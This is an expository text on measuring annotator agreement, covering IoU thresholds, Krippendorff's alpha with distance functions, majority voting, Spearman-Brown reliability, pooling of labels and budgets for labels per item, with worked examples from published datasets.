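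The right threshold depends on what the benchmark is for. If two boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways by a third of its width, their IoU is 0.5. A shift of a seventh gives 0.75. The looser threshold is suitable for testing whether a system noticed the current, and the stricter one for testing how precisely the system located it. *RipBench* treats the lower figure as a warning about scores at strict thresholds, where the reference boxes are uncertain.

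For text, Davidov, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026), in *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages*, tested the IoU threshold rather than adopting a conventional one. They compared a system's question-answer pairs with reference pairs. Several earlier studies of the same task had accepted an IoU of 0.3, but on manually checked examples, 0.5 gave the best balance between missed matches and wrong ones. The threshold has to be checked on the material being labeled because IoU gives every word equal weight. For example, "members of the council" and "no members of the council" have an IoU of 0.8, while "the new plan" and "plan" have an IoU of only 0.33.

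Some studies report F1 together with the average IoU of the matched pairs, which separates disagreement about what to mark from disagreement about where its edges lie. *TargetFinder* (2026), a study of detecting buttons and other controls on computer screens, compared three annotators with the main annotator on 15 screenshots. On one screenshot, the second annotator had an F1 of 0.857 and an average IoU of 0.931, while the third had an F1 of 1.000 and an average IoU of 0.930. Their matched boxes fit the main annotator's about equally well, but the second annotator had boxed a somewhat different set of controls.

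Any threshold also discards information about how badly two marks disagree. Prokhorov and Kalinin show two pairs of annotations with the same F1. In one, all the boxes are roughly in the right place but most fall short of the threshold, while in the other, only one box overlaps its counterpart and the rest are far away. They also shifted the boxes in the acne photographs by increasing amounts and checked whether agreement with the original boxes fell each time. On a scale where 1 means it always fell, F1 at a fixed threshold scored 0.790 and average IoU scored 0.993. Their own measure, which gives each pair of boxes a penalty that grows with distance, scored 0.998. They caution that the shifts were artificial and that they had no expert ratings of how serious real disagreements were.

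F1 scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare. An F1 of 0.8 with exact matching is a much stronger result than 0.8 with a threshold of 0.3. James notes that neither F1 nor gamma has a standard scale for interpretation, and describes exact matching as the usual practice for spans.

### Krippendorff's alpha with a distance function

Krippendorff's alpha is an alternative that corrects for chance without a list of categories. It uses a distance function, which takes any two labels and returns 0 if they are identical and a larger number the less similar they are. The formula is still $1 - D_o/D_e$, but $D_o$ is now the average distance between labels of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between labels of different items. $D_e$ stands in for chance because a translation of some other sentence is a fair substitute for one that a worker produced without reading the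 text. Alpha is 0 when two labels for the same item are, on average, as far apart as labels for different items.

Prokhorov and Kalinin report average distances between boxes that six annotators drew on pages of historical documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, boxes on the same page were 0.072 apart on average, and boxes on different pages were 0.440 apart. Alpha for location alone is therefore 1 − 0.072 / 0.440 = 0.84.

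When workers make several marks per item, the distance function has to compare whole sets of marks. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022) describe a simple way to do this in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*. The function averages the distances from each of one worker's marks to the nearest mark by the other worker, does the same in the other direction, and then averages the two results.

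In the council example, with 1 − IoU as the distance, Worker 1's three spans are 0, 0.5 and 1 away from their nearest counterparts, an average of 0.5. Worker 2's two spans are 0 and 0.5 away, an average of 0.25. The distance between the workers is the mean of these two averages, 0.375. If the workers were this far apart on every item, and annotations of different sentences were 0.9 apart on average, alpha would be 1 − 0.375 / 0.9 = 0.58. Unlike the matching behind F1, this method lets two marks share a nearest neighbour, so marking the same thing twice lowers agreement only slightly.

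The between-item average matters because a raw similarity score is hard to interpret alone. *Query-driven Document-level Scientific Evidence Extraction from Biomedical Studies* (2025) had four annotators redo part of a dataset of medical evidence. Agreement looked low on measures that count edits to the text, but the vectors a language model produced from the texts had an average similarity of 0.95 on one task and 0.90 on another. The researchers interpret this as strong agreement in meaning. They may be right, but sentences about different clinical trials can also have similar vectors. If unrelated annotations in the dataset averaged 0.85, a similarity of 0.90 would correspond to an alpha of only 0.33.

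Because $D_e$ comes from the dataset, alpha also depends on how varied the items are. If every photograph has one object in the centre, boxes from different photographs overlap heavily, so $D_e$ is small and alpha can be low even when workers draw nearly the same box. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one category dominates.

Papers on object detection sometimes use the name "Krippendorff's alpha" for a different calculation. *Label Convergence* (2024) uses 1 − IoU only to line up the boxes, then computes alpha on their categories, counting every mismatch equally. Prokhorov and Kalinin found that a thresholded alpha of this kind produced the same ties as F1 and the same score, 0.790, in their shifting test.

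### Seven tasks and several distances

Braylan and colleagues computed alpha for seven kinds of label, trying several distance functions on each. Four of the datasets contain human annotations, and three contain simulated ones.

| Labels | Lowest alpha (distance) | Highest alpha (distance) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion scores for headlines | 0.13 (exact match) | 0.21 (Euclidean distance) |
| Japanese-to-English translations | 0.17 (GLEU) | 0.45 (BERTScore) |
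| Boxes in images | 0.44 (number of boxes) | 0.69 (distance between corners) |
| Named entities in news | 0.33 (strict) | 0.41 (lenient) |
| Body keypoints, simulated | 0.04 (number of objects) | 0.67 (keypoint similarity) |
| Grammar trees, simulated | 0.84 (edits, adjusted for size difference) | 0.88 (plain edits) |
| Ranked lists, simulated | 0.20 (top five only) | 0.54 (whole list) |

For the translations, alpha depended heavily on the distance function. GLEU measures the word sequences that two sentences share. By that measure, two translations of the same sentence were on average 83% as far apart as translations of different sentences, so alpha was 0.17. BERTScore compares words using vectors from a language model, which brings different wordings of the same idea closer together. With BERTScore, the figure for the same translations fell to 55% and alpha rose to 0.45.

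Krippendorff proposed 0.667 as the lowest acceptable alpha, though for simpler kinds of label. The translations' alpha falls below that threshold under every distance tested. Braylan and colleagues consider most of these datasets reliable and conclude that no single cut-off suits such different tasks.

For named entities, the strict distance required the same words and the same entity type, such as person or organisation. The lenient distance gave partial credit for overlapping words and ignored the type. Two intermediate versions each made only one of these changes. Partial credit alone raised alpha from 0.33 to 0.36, and ignoring the type alone raised it from 0.33 to 0.38. Both changes together raised it to 0.41, so more than half of the total rise came from ignoring the type. Some of that rise may hide real disagreement, because a worker who labels "Washington" as a person and one who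 labels it as a place have understood the sentence differently.

### Why a higher alpha does not prove a better distance

A poor distance function can add noise and hide agreement, but the one with the highest alpha may ignore real disagreement, so a high alpha is not enough reason to choose it. For the named entities, a distance that compared only how many entities each worker had marked gave an alpha of 0.39, higher than the 0.33 from strict matching, although it treated two workers as identical if they marked the same number of entirely different names.

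Alpha compares only two average distances, so it also depends on how the distance is scaled. Suppose all labels of the same item are 0.4 apart and all labels of different items are 0.6 apart. Alpha is then 1 − 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.33. Squaring every distance raises alpha to 1 − 0.16 / 0.36 = 0.56, even though it keeps the pairs in the same order and so adds no information about who agrees with whom.

The averages also don't show how much the two sets of distances overlap. In a second invented dataset, labels of the same item are 0.1 apart half the time and 0.7 apart the other half, while labels of different items are 0.3 or 0.9 apart equally often. The averages are again 0.4 and 0.6, and alpha is again 0.33. But in the first dataset, every same-item pair is closer together than any different-item pair. In the second, no single cut-off separates the two kinds, because the same-item pairs that are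 0.7 apart are farther apart than the different-item pairs that are 0.3 apart.

Braylan and colleagues propose two measures that use all the distances instead of their averages. The KS measure, named after the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, is for choosing a distance function. For any cut-off $x$, let $F_o(x)$ be the share of same-item distances that are at most $x$, and $F_e(x)$ the same share for different items. KS is the largest gap between them:

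$$KS = \max_x \left[F_o(x) - F_e(x)\right]$$

The measure is 1 for the first invented dataset and 0.5 for the second, and squaring the distances doesn't change either value. Braylan and colleagues also describe the measure as 1 minus the test's p-value, but their published values fit the gap instead. With so many distances, 1 minus the p-value would be almost exactly 1 throughout.

Once the distance function is fixed, sigma is used to judge the labels. It is the share of same-item distances for which fewer than 5% of different-item distances are smaller. A sigma of 0.90 means that 90% of the pairs of labels for the same item are closer together than would be likely by chance. Braylan and colleagues treat sigma as a lower bound on agreement, because pairs that fail this test may still agree.

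| Labels and distance | Alpha | KS | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations, Levenshtein (word edits) | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Translations, BLEU (shared word sequences) | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Translations, GLEU | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Translations, BERTScore | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Boxes, number of boxes | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Boxes, distance between corners | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Boxes, IoU | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
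| Boxes, generalised IoU | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Alpha is higher for the crude count of word edits than for GLEU, and far higher for the distance between corners than for either version of IoU. KS and sigma give the reverse rankings, which Braylan and colleagues expected from earlier research. For named entities, KS is higher for the lenient distance than for the strict one (0.78 against 0.73), but sigma is slightly lower (0.63 against 0.66).

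KS can also mislead, because it scores a distance by how well it separates labels of the same item from labels of different items, which can be easy. "The council approved the plan" and "The council rejected the plan" are much closer to each other than to a sentence about football, so a distance could have a nearly perfect KS and still treat opposite translations as agreement. Matching the expected order is also indirect evidence, because nobody knew how much the workers truly agreed.

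### Checking a distance against known agreement

Wullschleger and colleagues built test data in which the true agreement was known. They drew 100 concepts at a time from medical vocabularies that list several names for each concept, and assigned each of two simulated annotators a randomly chosen name for every concept. For a chosen share of the pairs, they replaced the second annotator's concept with a different one. They could then compare the true kappa with the kappa that each similarity measure produced from the names alone.

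The best measures based on language models came much closer to the true agreement than exact matching or edit distance did. Nearly all measures had larger errors when true agreement was high. The error grew fastest for exact matching, which misses a match whenever two annotators use different names for the same thing.

Comparing vectors worked well when Wullschleger and colleagues replaced concepts with random ones, but the errors grew considerably when they chose closely related replacements, such as a neighbouring disease in the same classification. Similar vectors indicate that two meanings are related, but not that they are identical. KS would not reveal this weakness because it compares labels of the same item with labels of mostly unrelated items.

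They also tested the measures on two real collections of images that had both free-text descriptions and standard labels. On chest X-rays that several radiologists had described, exact matching missed the true kappa by 0.375. The best measure there, a language model that judged whether each text implied the other, missed it by 0.061. No measure was best on both collections. A smaller medical language model missed the true kappa by only 0.005 on skin images but by 0.258 on the X-rays.

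## Why combining redundant labels raises agreement

Consolidated annotations usually agree better than single workers' annotations, even with the same matching rule and statistic, for three reasons. A vote or an average cancels some of the workers' errors, pooling restores labels that one worker missed, and a reviewer can put differently worded labels into a common form. The first two generally make the labels more accurate, whereas the third only makes equivalent labels easier to match.

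### Votes cancel independent errors

Suppose every item belongs to one of two categories, and each worker picks the right one with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two workers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If workers are right 80% of the time, they agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of items. A majority of three is right when all three workers are right or exactly two are:

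$$P_3 = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

This comes to 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%. Two majorities from separate groups therefore agree on 0.896² + 0.104², or about 81% of items. Larger groups do better still:

| Votes per item | Majority label is right | Two majority labels agree | Kappa, if both categories are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
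| 9 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Agreement goes from "fair" to "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale, although no worker has become more careful. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy rises with the number of voters and approaches 100%.

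Researchers can also work backwards from agreement to accuracy. For *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a competition on judging how similar stories are, two annotators gave the same answer on 831 of 1,237 items, or 67%. The organisers assumed equally good annotators and equally hard items, and allowed for a tendency to favour one position on the screen. They estimated that each annotator was right 78% of the time, and that a label on which two annotators agreed was right almost 92% of the time. The simple formulas give nearly the same result. At 78% accuracy, two workers are both right on 61% of items and agree on 66%, so about 93% of the labels they agree on are right. If the annotators tended to make the same errors, both estimates would be too high, because they would agree on more wrong answers.

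### Errors that fall on the same items

Workers who answer separately can still make related errors, because some items are harder than others. Suppose every worker is right on half the items and has a 60% chance of being right on each of the others. Average accuracy is still 80%, but two workers now agree on 76% of items, and two three-worker majorities agree on 77%. Voting adds one percentage point of agreement instead of thirteen because workers already agree on the easy items, and three votes are too few to help much on the hard ones.

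In this example, the correlation between two workers' errors is 0.25, and the majority of three is right on 82% of items. The same correlation can produce a different majority accuracy if it arises differently. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes a model in which all voters sometimes copy one common vote and otherwise vote independently. If they copy on a quarter of the items, the correlation is again 0.25, but the majority is right on 87%. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), the chance of a right answer varies from item to item following a beta distribution, and the formula gives a majority accuracy of 84% for the same correlation. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits Kaniovski (2010) with showing that pairwise correlations do not determine how accurate a majority will be.

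Combining labels loses nearly all its benefit when the labelers' errors are highly correlated. *Unanimously Bullish* tested three language models that predicted share prices. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, and their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time. It would have been right 64.9% of the time if their errors had been independent.

Researchers often express the loss as an effective number of independent votes. For $k$ votes whose errors have an average correlation of $r$, it is

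$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

This number cannot exceed $1/r$, however large the group. At a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a thousand is equivalent to about ten independent voters (*Odds Law*, 2026). The formula describes how much the share of votes varies by chance, so it is only a rough guide to the majority's accuracy.

Human annotators have this problem too, though perhaps less than language models do. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) had nine models label 1,000 items from each of three collections of language-inference questions, and counted a label as an error if it differed from the majority label from 100 human annotators. The nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes. The corresponding figures for human annotators were 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 for the three collections.

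### Averages and the Spearman-Brown formula

For numerical ratings, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between items rather than from error. Suppose each rating is the item's true value plus an independent error. If the true values have variance $\sigma_T^2$ and the errors have variance $\sigma_E^2$, the reliability of a single rating is

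$$\rho_1 = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

Averaging $k$ ratings leaves the true value unchanged and divides the error variance by $k$. Substituting $\sigma_E^2/k$ for $\sigma_E^2$ and simplifying gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\,\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho_1}$$

If single ratings have a reliability of 0.574, the formula gives a reliability of 0.73 for the mean of two ratings, 0.80 for three, 0.87 for five and 0.95 for thirteen. Going from one rating to two therefore raises reliability more than going from five to thirteen.

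Solving for $k$ shows how many ratings a target requires:

$$k = \frac{\rho_k\,(1-\rho_1)}{\rho_1\,(1-\rho_k)}$$

*PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models make drawings, used the formula to decide how many human ratings to collect. From a pilot with 30 drawings, the researchers calculated that a reliability of 0.75 would take 12 ratings per drawing for creativity and 8 for recognisability, so they collected 12 for both. The required number can differ considerably within one project. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of meaning in and out of context, a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item without context but 25 to 29 with it.

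As with votes, the gain shrinks if workers influence each other. Suppose the members of each group can see one another's ratings, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.1, while separate groups remain independent. With a single-rating reliability of 0.574, the mean of 13 ratings has a reliability of 0.89 instead of 0.95. More ratings could not raise it above 0.93, because averaging does not remove the error that the whole group shares.

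### k-rater reliability in WordSim-353

Wong and Paritosh tested these predictions by repeating a real labelling project. They call the chance-corrected agreement between consolidated ratings *k-rater reliability*, where $k$ is the number of ratings combined into each consolidated rating. Researchers can compute it with any statistic that suits the labels, such as kappa or alpha.

Two later studies collected WordSim-353 similarity ratings again on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each using the original instructions and 13 ratings per word pair. In the original study, the same 13 people rated all 353 pairs, but the new studies limited how much any one worker could contribute, which is now the more common practice.

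Wong and Paritosh estimated k-rater reliability in three ways:

- The empirical method compares the two replications directly. They drew $k$ ratings per pair from each, averaged them, and computed Krippendorff's alpha between the two sets of means. Alpha was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for means of 13.
- The bootstrap needs only one set of ratings. It draws 13 ratings for each pair at random with replacement from the 13 available, treats every such draw as a new replication, and compares the resulting means. On one of the replications this gave 0.943.
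- The analytical method computes the reliability of a mean from the variation within and between items. It matched the empirical results closely at every value of $k$.

On the original WordSim data, for which only one set of ratings exists, the analytical method gave 0.590 for single ratings and 0.950 for means of 13, and the bootstrap gave 0.953. With just two ratings per pair, the Spearman-Brown formula followed the empirical curve up to means of 13, for which the empirical method needs 26 ratings per pair. This is good evidence that the formula works for averaged ratings of word similarity, but Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent formula for majority votes. The vote calculation above works only because it assumes that every worker has the same accuracy on every item.

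Wong and Paritosh think that reporting only the single-rating figure puts people off datasets on subjective matters, such as emotion or toxicity, where single ratings rarely agree well. They also expect the objection that researchers could get a high score by adding ratings instead of writing better instructions, which is partly why they want both figures. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a dataset can reach a reliability of 0.90 with one rating per item if single ratings have a reliability of 0.90, or with 81 ratings per item if they have a reliability of 0.10. The data would be equally reliable in both cases, but in the second the workers barely agreed on what they were rating. Wong and Paritosh leave open whether verbal bands such as "substantial" should apply to consolidated labels.

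Many papers report neither figure. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025 and found that agreement values were often missing, especially when the labels were used to evaluate models.

### Pooling fills in omissions

When workers mark spans or list labels, they often fail by leaving something out, and pooling can correct this without any vote. Suppose each worker finds a share $c$ of the true labels, independently of other workers, and adds no false ones. If there are $T$ true labels, each worker marks $cT$ of them and two workers have $c^2T$ in common. Their F1 is then

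$$F_1 = \frac{2c^2T}{cT + cT} = c$$

Workers who each find 80% of the labels therefore have an F1 of 0.80. Two workers who pool their labels miss only what both missed, so together they find $1-(1-c)^2$, or 96%. Two pooled pairs have an F1 of 0.96, and two pooled groups of three would reach 0.99.

Voting works less well here than pooling. A majority vote of three workers would keep each true label 89.6% of the time, less often than pooling two workers' labels would. Keeping only the labels that both workers in a pair found would lower F1 to 0.64. An omission is weak evidence against a label that someone else found, so the consolidation rule should not count it as a vote against that label.

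Pooling also keeps every false label the workers add. Suppose each worker adds false labels equal to 10% of the number of true ones, and no two workers add the same ones. The F1 between two single workers is 0.64 / 0.90 = 0.71. Pooled pairs find 96% of the true labels but have twice as many false ones as a single worker, so the F1 between two pairs is 0.92 / 1.16 = 0.79. If each worker adds more than about one false label for every three true ones, pooling lowers agreement. A reviewer who removes false labels can preserve most of the gain.

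The other assumption is that workers miss different labels. In practice, some labels are obvious and others are easy to overlook. If everyone finds 60% of the labels, and each worker has an even chance of finding each of the rest, the average worker still finds 80%. F1 is then 0.875 between two workers and 0.917 between two pooled pairs, a gain of about 4 points instead of 16. If everyone overlooked the same fifth of the labels, F1 would be 1 before pooling, so pooling could not raise it.

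Dependence between annotators can help when each one builds on the others' work. In *Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)* (2025), annotators describe an image one after another, each adding to what the others have written, until the latest one judges the description detailed enough. This took 3.2 annotators per image on average. Two were enough for images with up to 60 units of meaning, and more complex images needed at least three. Later annotators worked more slowly because the obvious content had already been described. Working in sequence focuses annotators on what is missing, but it produces no independent annotations, so the researchers cannot measure worker-vs-worker agreement.

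### A reviewer gives labels a common form

Two workers can also express the same finding differently. In the council example, the questions about the plan differed in voice and the answers by one word. Suppose two groups each produce a mix of such forms, and each group's reviewer, following a guide, chooses the passive question and the shorter answer. The consolidated annotations will then match exactly, although nobody has corrected an error or filled a gap.

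The size of this gain depends on how consistently the reviewers apply the common form. Suppose workers choose between two equivalent forms at random, so their exact agreement is 50%. If each reviewer uses the common form 90% of the time, exact agreement rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. A matching rule that accepted both forms would have given 100% agreement before and after the review.

The two reviewers must follow the *same* conventions. If one always chose the passive and the other always chose the active, exact agreement would fall from 50% to zero. Shared written instructions are a legitimate source of consistency because, unlike a single reviewer's unwritten habits, they can be used by anyone who repeats the project.

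When a reviewer merges two people's work, as in QA-SRL, all three causes can raise agreement at once. A higher score alone does not show how much each contributed.

### The super-annotator in Natural Questions

Voting can also produce a common form without a reviewer if the consolidation rule picks the most popular answer. Natural Questions is a benchmark of real Google searches, each paired with a Wikipedia page. Annotators from a pool of about 50 marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and a short answer, usually a name or phrase. They could also mark that the page had no suitable answer.

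*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) collected 25 annotations for each of 302 examples to study how much people vary. It set five aside as the reference and pooled the other twenty into a "super-annotator". For long answers, the super-annotator gave no answer if fewer than eight of the twenty had given one. Otherwise it gave the answer most of them had chosen.

Scoring followed the benchmark's own rule. If at least two of the five reference annotators had given an answer, the response had to match an answer from at least one of the five. If fewer than two had, the right response was no answer. Under this rule, the super-annotator did much better than a single annotator:

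| Answer | Annotator | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Single | 80.4 | 67.6 | 73.4 |
| Long | Super-annotator | 90.0 | 84.6 | 87.2 |
| Short | Single | 63.4 | 52.6 | 57.5 |
| Short | Super-annotator | 79.1 | 72.6 | 75.7 |

Pooling labels raised F1 by 13.8 points for long answers and 18.2 for short ones. Recall rose more than precision for both, as one would expect if single annotators often gave no answer where others found one.

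Short answers also had more room for improvement because annotators drew their boundaries in more ways. The most common long answer to a question accounted for 83% of the long annotations, but the most common short answer for only 64% of the short ones. When asked where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle, 14 of the 25 annotators marked some part of "to the lungs". Six marked the whole phrase, four "the lungs" and four "lungs", so two of them picked at random had only a 30% chance of having marked exactly the same words. Six others chose a more precise phrase, and five thought the page had no adequate short answer.

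The study compares one large pool with five separate annotations, and a response can match any one of the five, so it does not strictly measure consolidated agreement. Comparing two super-annotators would have required a second pool and might have given a different figure. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also drew the examples for the long-answer study from questions for which an earlier annotator had found an answer. About half the questions in the full dataset have no answer, so the human scores may not apply to the dataset as a whole.

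### Why the two groups must not overlap

If the same person's label counts towards both consolidated annotations of an item, the comparison partly matches that label with itself. The effect is easy to calculate for majorities of three workers who are each right 80% of the time:

| Workers in both groups | Agreement between majorities | Accuracy of each majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
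| 1 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

For example, two majorities might share one worker, who is right 80% of the time. When that worker is right, each majority is right unless both of its other members are wrong, so it is right with probability 0.96. When the shared worker is wrong, each majority is right only if both of its other members are right, which has probability 0.64. Agreement is 0.8 × (0.96² + 0.04²) + 0.2 × (0.64² + 0.36²) = 0.85. The overlap makes the labels look more repeatable but doesn't make them more accurate.

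Asking the shared worker to label the item again for the second group would not solve the problem, because people often repeat their own mistakes and preferences. The rule should cover reviewers too, because anyone who reviews both groups' work will introduce the same preferred wording and judgement into both annotations. The second group also should not see the first group's labels.

The bootstrap has a milder form of the same problem, because its two artificial replications reuse the same workers' ratings and so share any accidental errors in them. With 13 ratings per item this hardly matters, as the WordSim results show. With three ratings per item and a single-rating reliability of 0.574, the bootstrap would give about 0.88 on average, while the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.80.

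Splitting each item's workers into two halves avoids this problem. When ratings are averaged, the Spearman-Brown formula can correct for the smaller size of each half. If the reliability is 0.89 with six ratings per half, the formula gives 2 × 0.89 / (1 + 0.89) = 0.94 for all twelve.

### How many labels per item are worth buying

With a fixed budget, collecting more labels per item means labeling fewer items. Suppose researchers can afford 3,000 yes-or-no labels from workers who are right 80% of the time, and want to compare two systems whose true accuracies are 90% and 85%. When the systems give different answers to an item, one of them is right. A correct label credits that system, and a wrong label credits the other. If label errors are independent of the systems' errors, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $2P-1$, where $P$ is the accuracy of the labels.

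Single labels shrink the five-point gap to 3.0 points, and majorities of three shrink it to about 4.0. But single labels cover 3,000 items instead of 1,000, which makes the random error in the gap about 1.7 times smaller. Relative to that error, the gap is about 30% larger with single labels, so they are better for deciding which system is ahead. However, they give less accurate estimates of each system's score, since a perfect system would score 80% on single labels and 90% on majority labels.

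The calculation also excludes the cost of new items. If writing or finding an item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label, taking the majority of three labels per item is a better use of the budget, even for comparing systems. Agreement also can't be measured on a dataset with only one label per item.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied the trade-off by simulation in *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted models to the human labels in five datasets, then simulated one system that answered like the human annotators and another that was slightly worse. They looked for the smallest total number of labels that would reliably show which system was better. When they scored systems on how often they matched the most popular label, one or two labels per item worked best on four of the datasets, while the fifth, which had twelve categories, needed 100. When they instead compared the full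 spread of answers, the best number was between 40 and 240 labels per item, though the total never exceeded 1,000.

Based on these results, Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, advise researchers who care about the majority label to collect more items, and those who care about the range of opinion to collect more labels per item, often more than ten. They consider the usual three to five labels per item too few for many purposes. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), similarly concluded that even five to ten responses per item were often too few for numerical ratings.

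The advice on majority labels is uncertain because the simulated systems in *Forest vs Tree* gave as many answers to each item as the human annotators did. More answers per item therefore also improved the weaker system's most common answer and hid some of its errors. A system that gives one fixed answer would not benefit this way.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports a later simulation that resampled real labels instead of drawing new ones from a fitted model. For accuracy against the most popular label, the best number of labels per item was 40 on a set of chatbot conversations and 100 on a set of possibly offensive texts, where *Forest vs Tree* had found 1 and 2. The two studies introduced errors into the weaker system differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they don't support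 a universal rule for how many labels to collect.

The same paper shows that researchers can underestimate how many labels they need if they ignore that one worker labels many items. In one dataset, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. When the simulation treated the labels on each item as unrelated to those on other items, 500 labels seemed enough to tell two systems apart by accuracy. When it kept the batches together, the number rose to 2,500. A worker's habits affect a whole batch, so 20 labels from one person contain less information than 20 from different people.

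More items therefore help most when they also bring in more workers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found a similar limit for language models that score other models' answers. On one benchmark, the reliability of a single judge's scores could not exceed 0.60, however many items it scored. On three of the four benchmarks, two judges with 30 items did better than one judge could with any number of items.

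Extra labels on the same item bring diminishing returns. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how much additional labels improved forecasts of annotators' votes in three collections of emotional conversations. The second additional label reduced forecasting error by a third to two-fifths of the amount that the first did. When the aim was to cover many items, spreading the budget evenly beat concentrating it on fewer items at all 15 budgets tested, and the difference was statistically significant at 14 of them.

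Researchers need considerably more labels if they want to record the disagreement itself. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models on labels from 3 to 100 annotators per item. About ten annotators were enough for a model to learn the typical spread of answers, but it took 20 to 50 to learn *which* items people disagreed on. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found little improvement beyond 20 annotators when measuring how far opinion splits into opposing camps.

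A project can collect more labels for some examples than for others. Natural Questions has one annotation for each of its 307,373 training examples and five for each of the 15,672 examples used to tune or test systems. Kwiatkowski and colleagues chose five because it was likely to be much more robust than one and still affordable for thousands of examples. They collected 25 annotations each only for the 302 examples they used to study how much annotators vary.

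## How strict matching turns equivalent labels into disagreements

Collecting more labels per item does not remove disagreement that comes from the matching rule. Braylan and colleagues list the measurement method as one source of measured disagreement, along with tired workers, difficult items and confusing instructions. A strict rule adds the most disagreement when workers can express the same label in many ways, as when they write text or mark spans.

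### Kinds of difference

When two labels differ, the difference may be only in form or level of detail. The labels may also be different answers that are both acceptable, or one may be wrong. Which of these cases should count as disagreement depends on what the agreement figure is for.

| Difference | Example | When it should count |
|---|---|---|
| Form only | "What was approved?" and "What did someone approve?" | Only if exact wording or exact edges matter |
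| Level of detail | "causes" and "associated with" | If systems must give the finer answer |
| Different acceptable answers | "whistle" and "feedback" for the same eerie sound | If the benchmark stores only one answer |
| Real error | "the plan" as the answer to "Who approved something?" | Always |

Differences in form include tense, voice, synonyms, spelling, units and span boundaries. The labels alone do not always show whether a difference is only in form. *AutoVerifier* (2026), a study of automatic answer checking, gives the example of a torque written as "6.79Nm" and "6.79". These are equivalent if the question asks for newton metres, but otherwise the bare number could be in any unit. "Who approves something?" and "Who approved something?" ask the same thing about a single past meeting, but a benchmark about the timing of events would have to distinguish them.

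When two annotators mark the same error with different span edges, their agreement score can depend heavily on the matching method. In an example from *MisSpans* (2026), a dataset of false statements in news, a sentence claims that vaccines harm children. One annotator marks "cause serious long term" and the other marks "long term side effects". Both have found the same false claim, but ordinary exact matching gives an F1 of 0. The dataset's own "exact" method cuts the marked text wherever the annotators differ, which gives 0.5, and its relaxed method gives 1. An IoU threshold of 0.5 would also give 0, because the spans share only two of the six marked words.

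Palomaki, Rhinehart and Tseng (2018) argue in *A Case for a Range of Acceptable Annotations* that many items have more than one right label, but not an unlimited number. They use "acceptable variation" for the range of labels that meet the task's quality standard, which they define by the requester's needs. In one example, 15 workers read a sentence saying that fungi may cause fungal infections and chose one or more relations between the two. "Causes" received 13 votes and "associated with" received one. Palomaki and colleagues accept the broader label despite its single vote because it is also true.

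The number of votes is therefore a poor guide to whether a label is acceptable. When ten workers described a recording of an electric kitchen beater, most wrongly wrote "drill", while two wrote "machine", which is vague but correct. For a sentence about riboflavin and riboflavin deficiency, Palomaki and colleagues accept "prevents", which only one worker chose, because a recommended intake of riboflavin prevents the deficiency. They think "symptom", which received three votes, is probably outside the acceptable range.

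These examples show that acceptable variation exists, but not how common it is. Palomaki and colleagues sorted the labels by hand and did not test whether other people would sort them the same way. Because the requester sets the standard, they could declare awkward disagreements acceptable after seeing them. Writing the standard down before measuring agreement would prevent this.

Acceptable answers are not always equivalent. "Prevents" and "associated with" can both be acceptable, but a benchmark that stores one of them as its reference answer will mark down a system that gives the other. If two workers choose different ones, this is a real disagreement when judging how repeatable the reference answers are, but not when judging the workers, since neither made a mistake.

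Projects often check workers by mixing in items with known answers. Palomaki and colleagues warn that these checks can penalise people for acceptable labels, and suggest using questions that have only one reasonable answer. A pattern of disagreement is better evidence of poor work than a single mismatch. They cite a study by Aroyo and Welty that used three such patterns, including consistent disagreement with other workers across tasks, to classify 12 of 110 workers as low-quality, with 98% accuracy.

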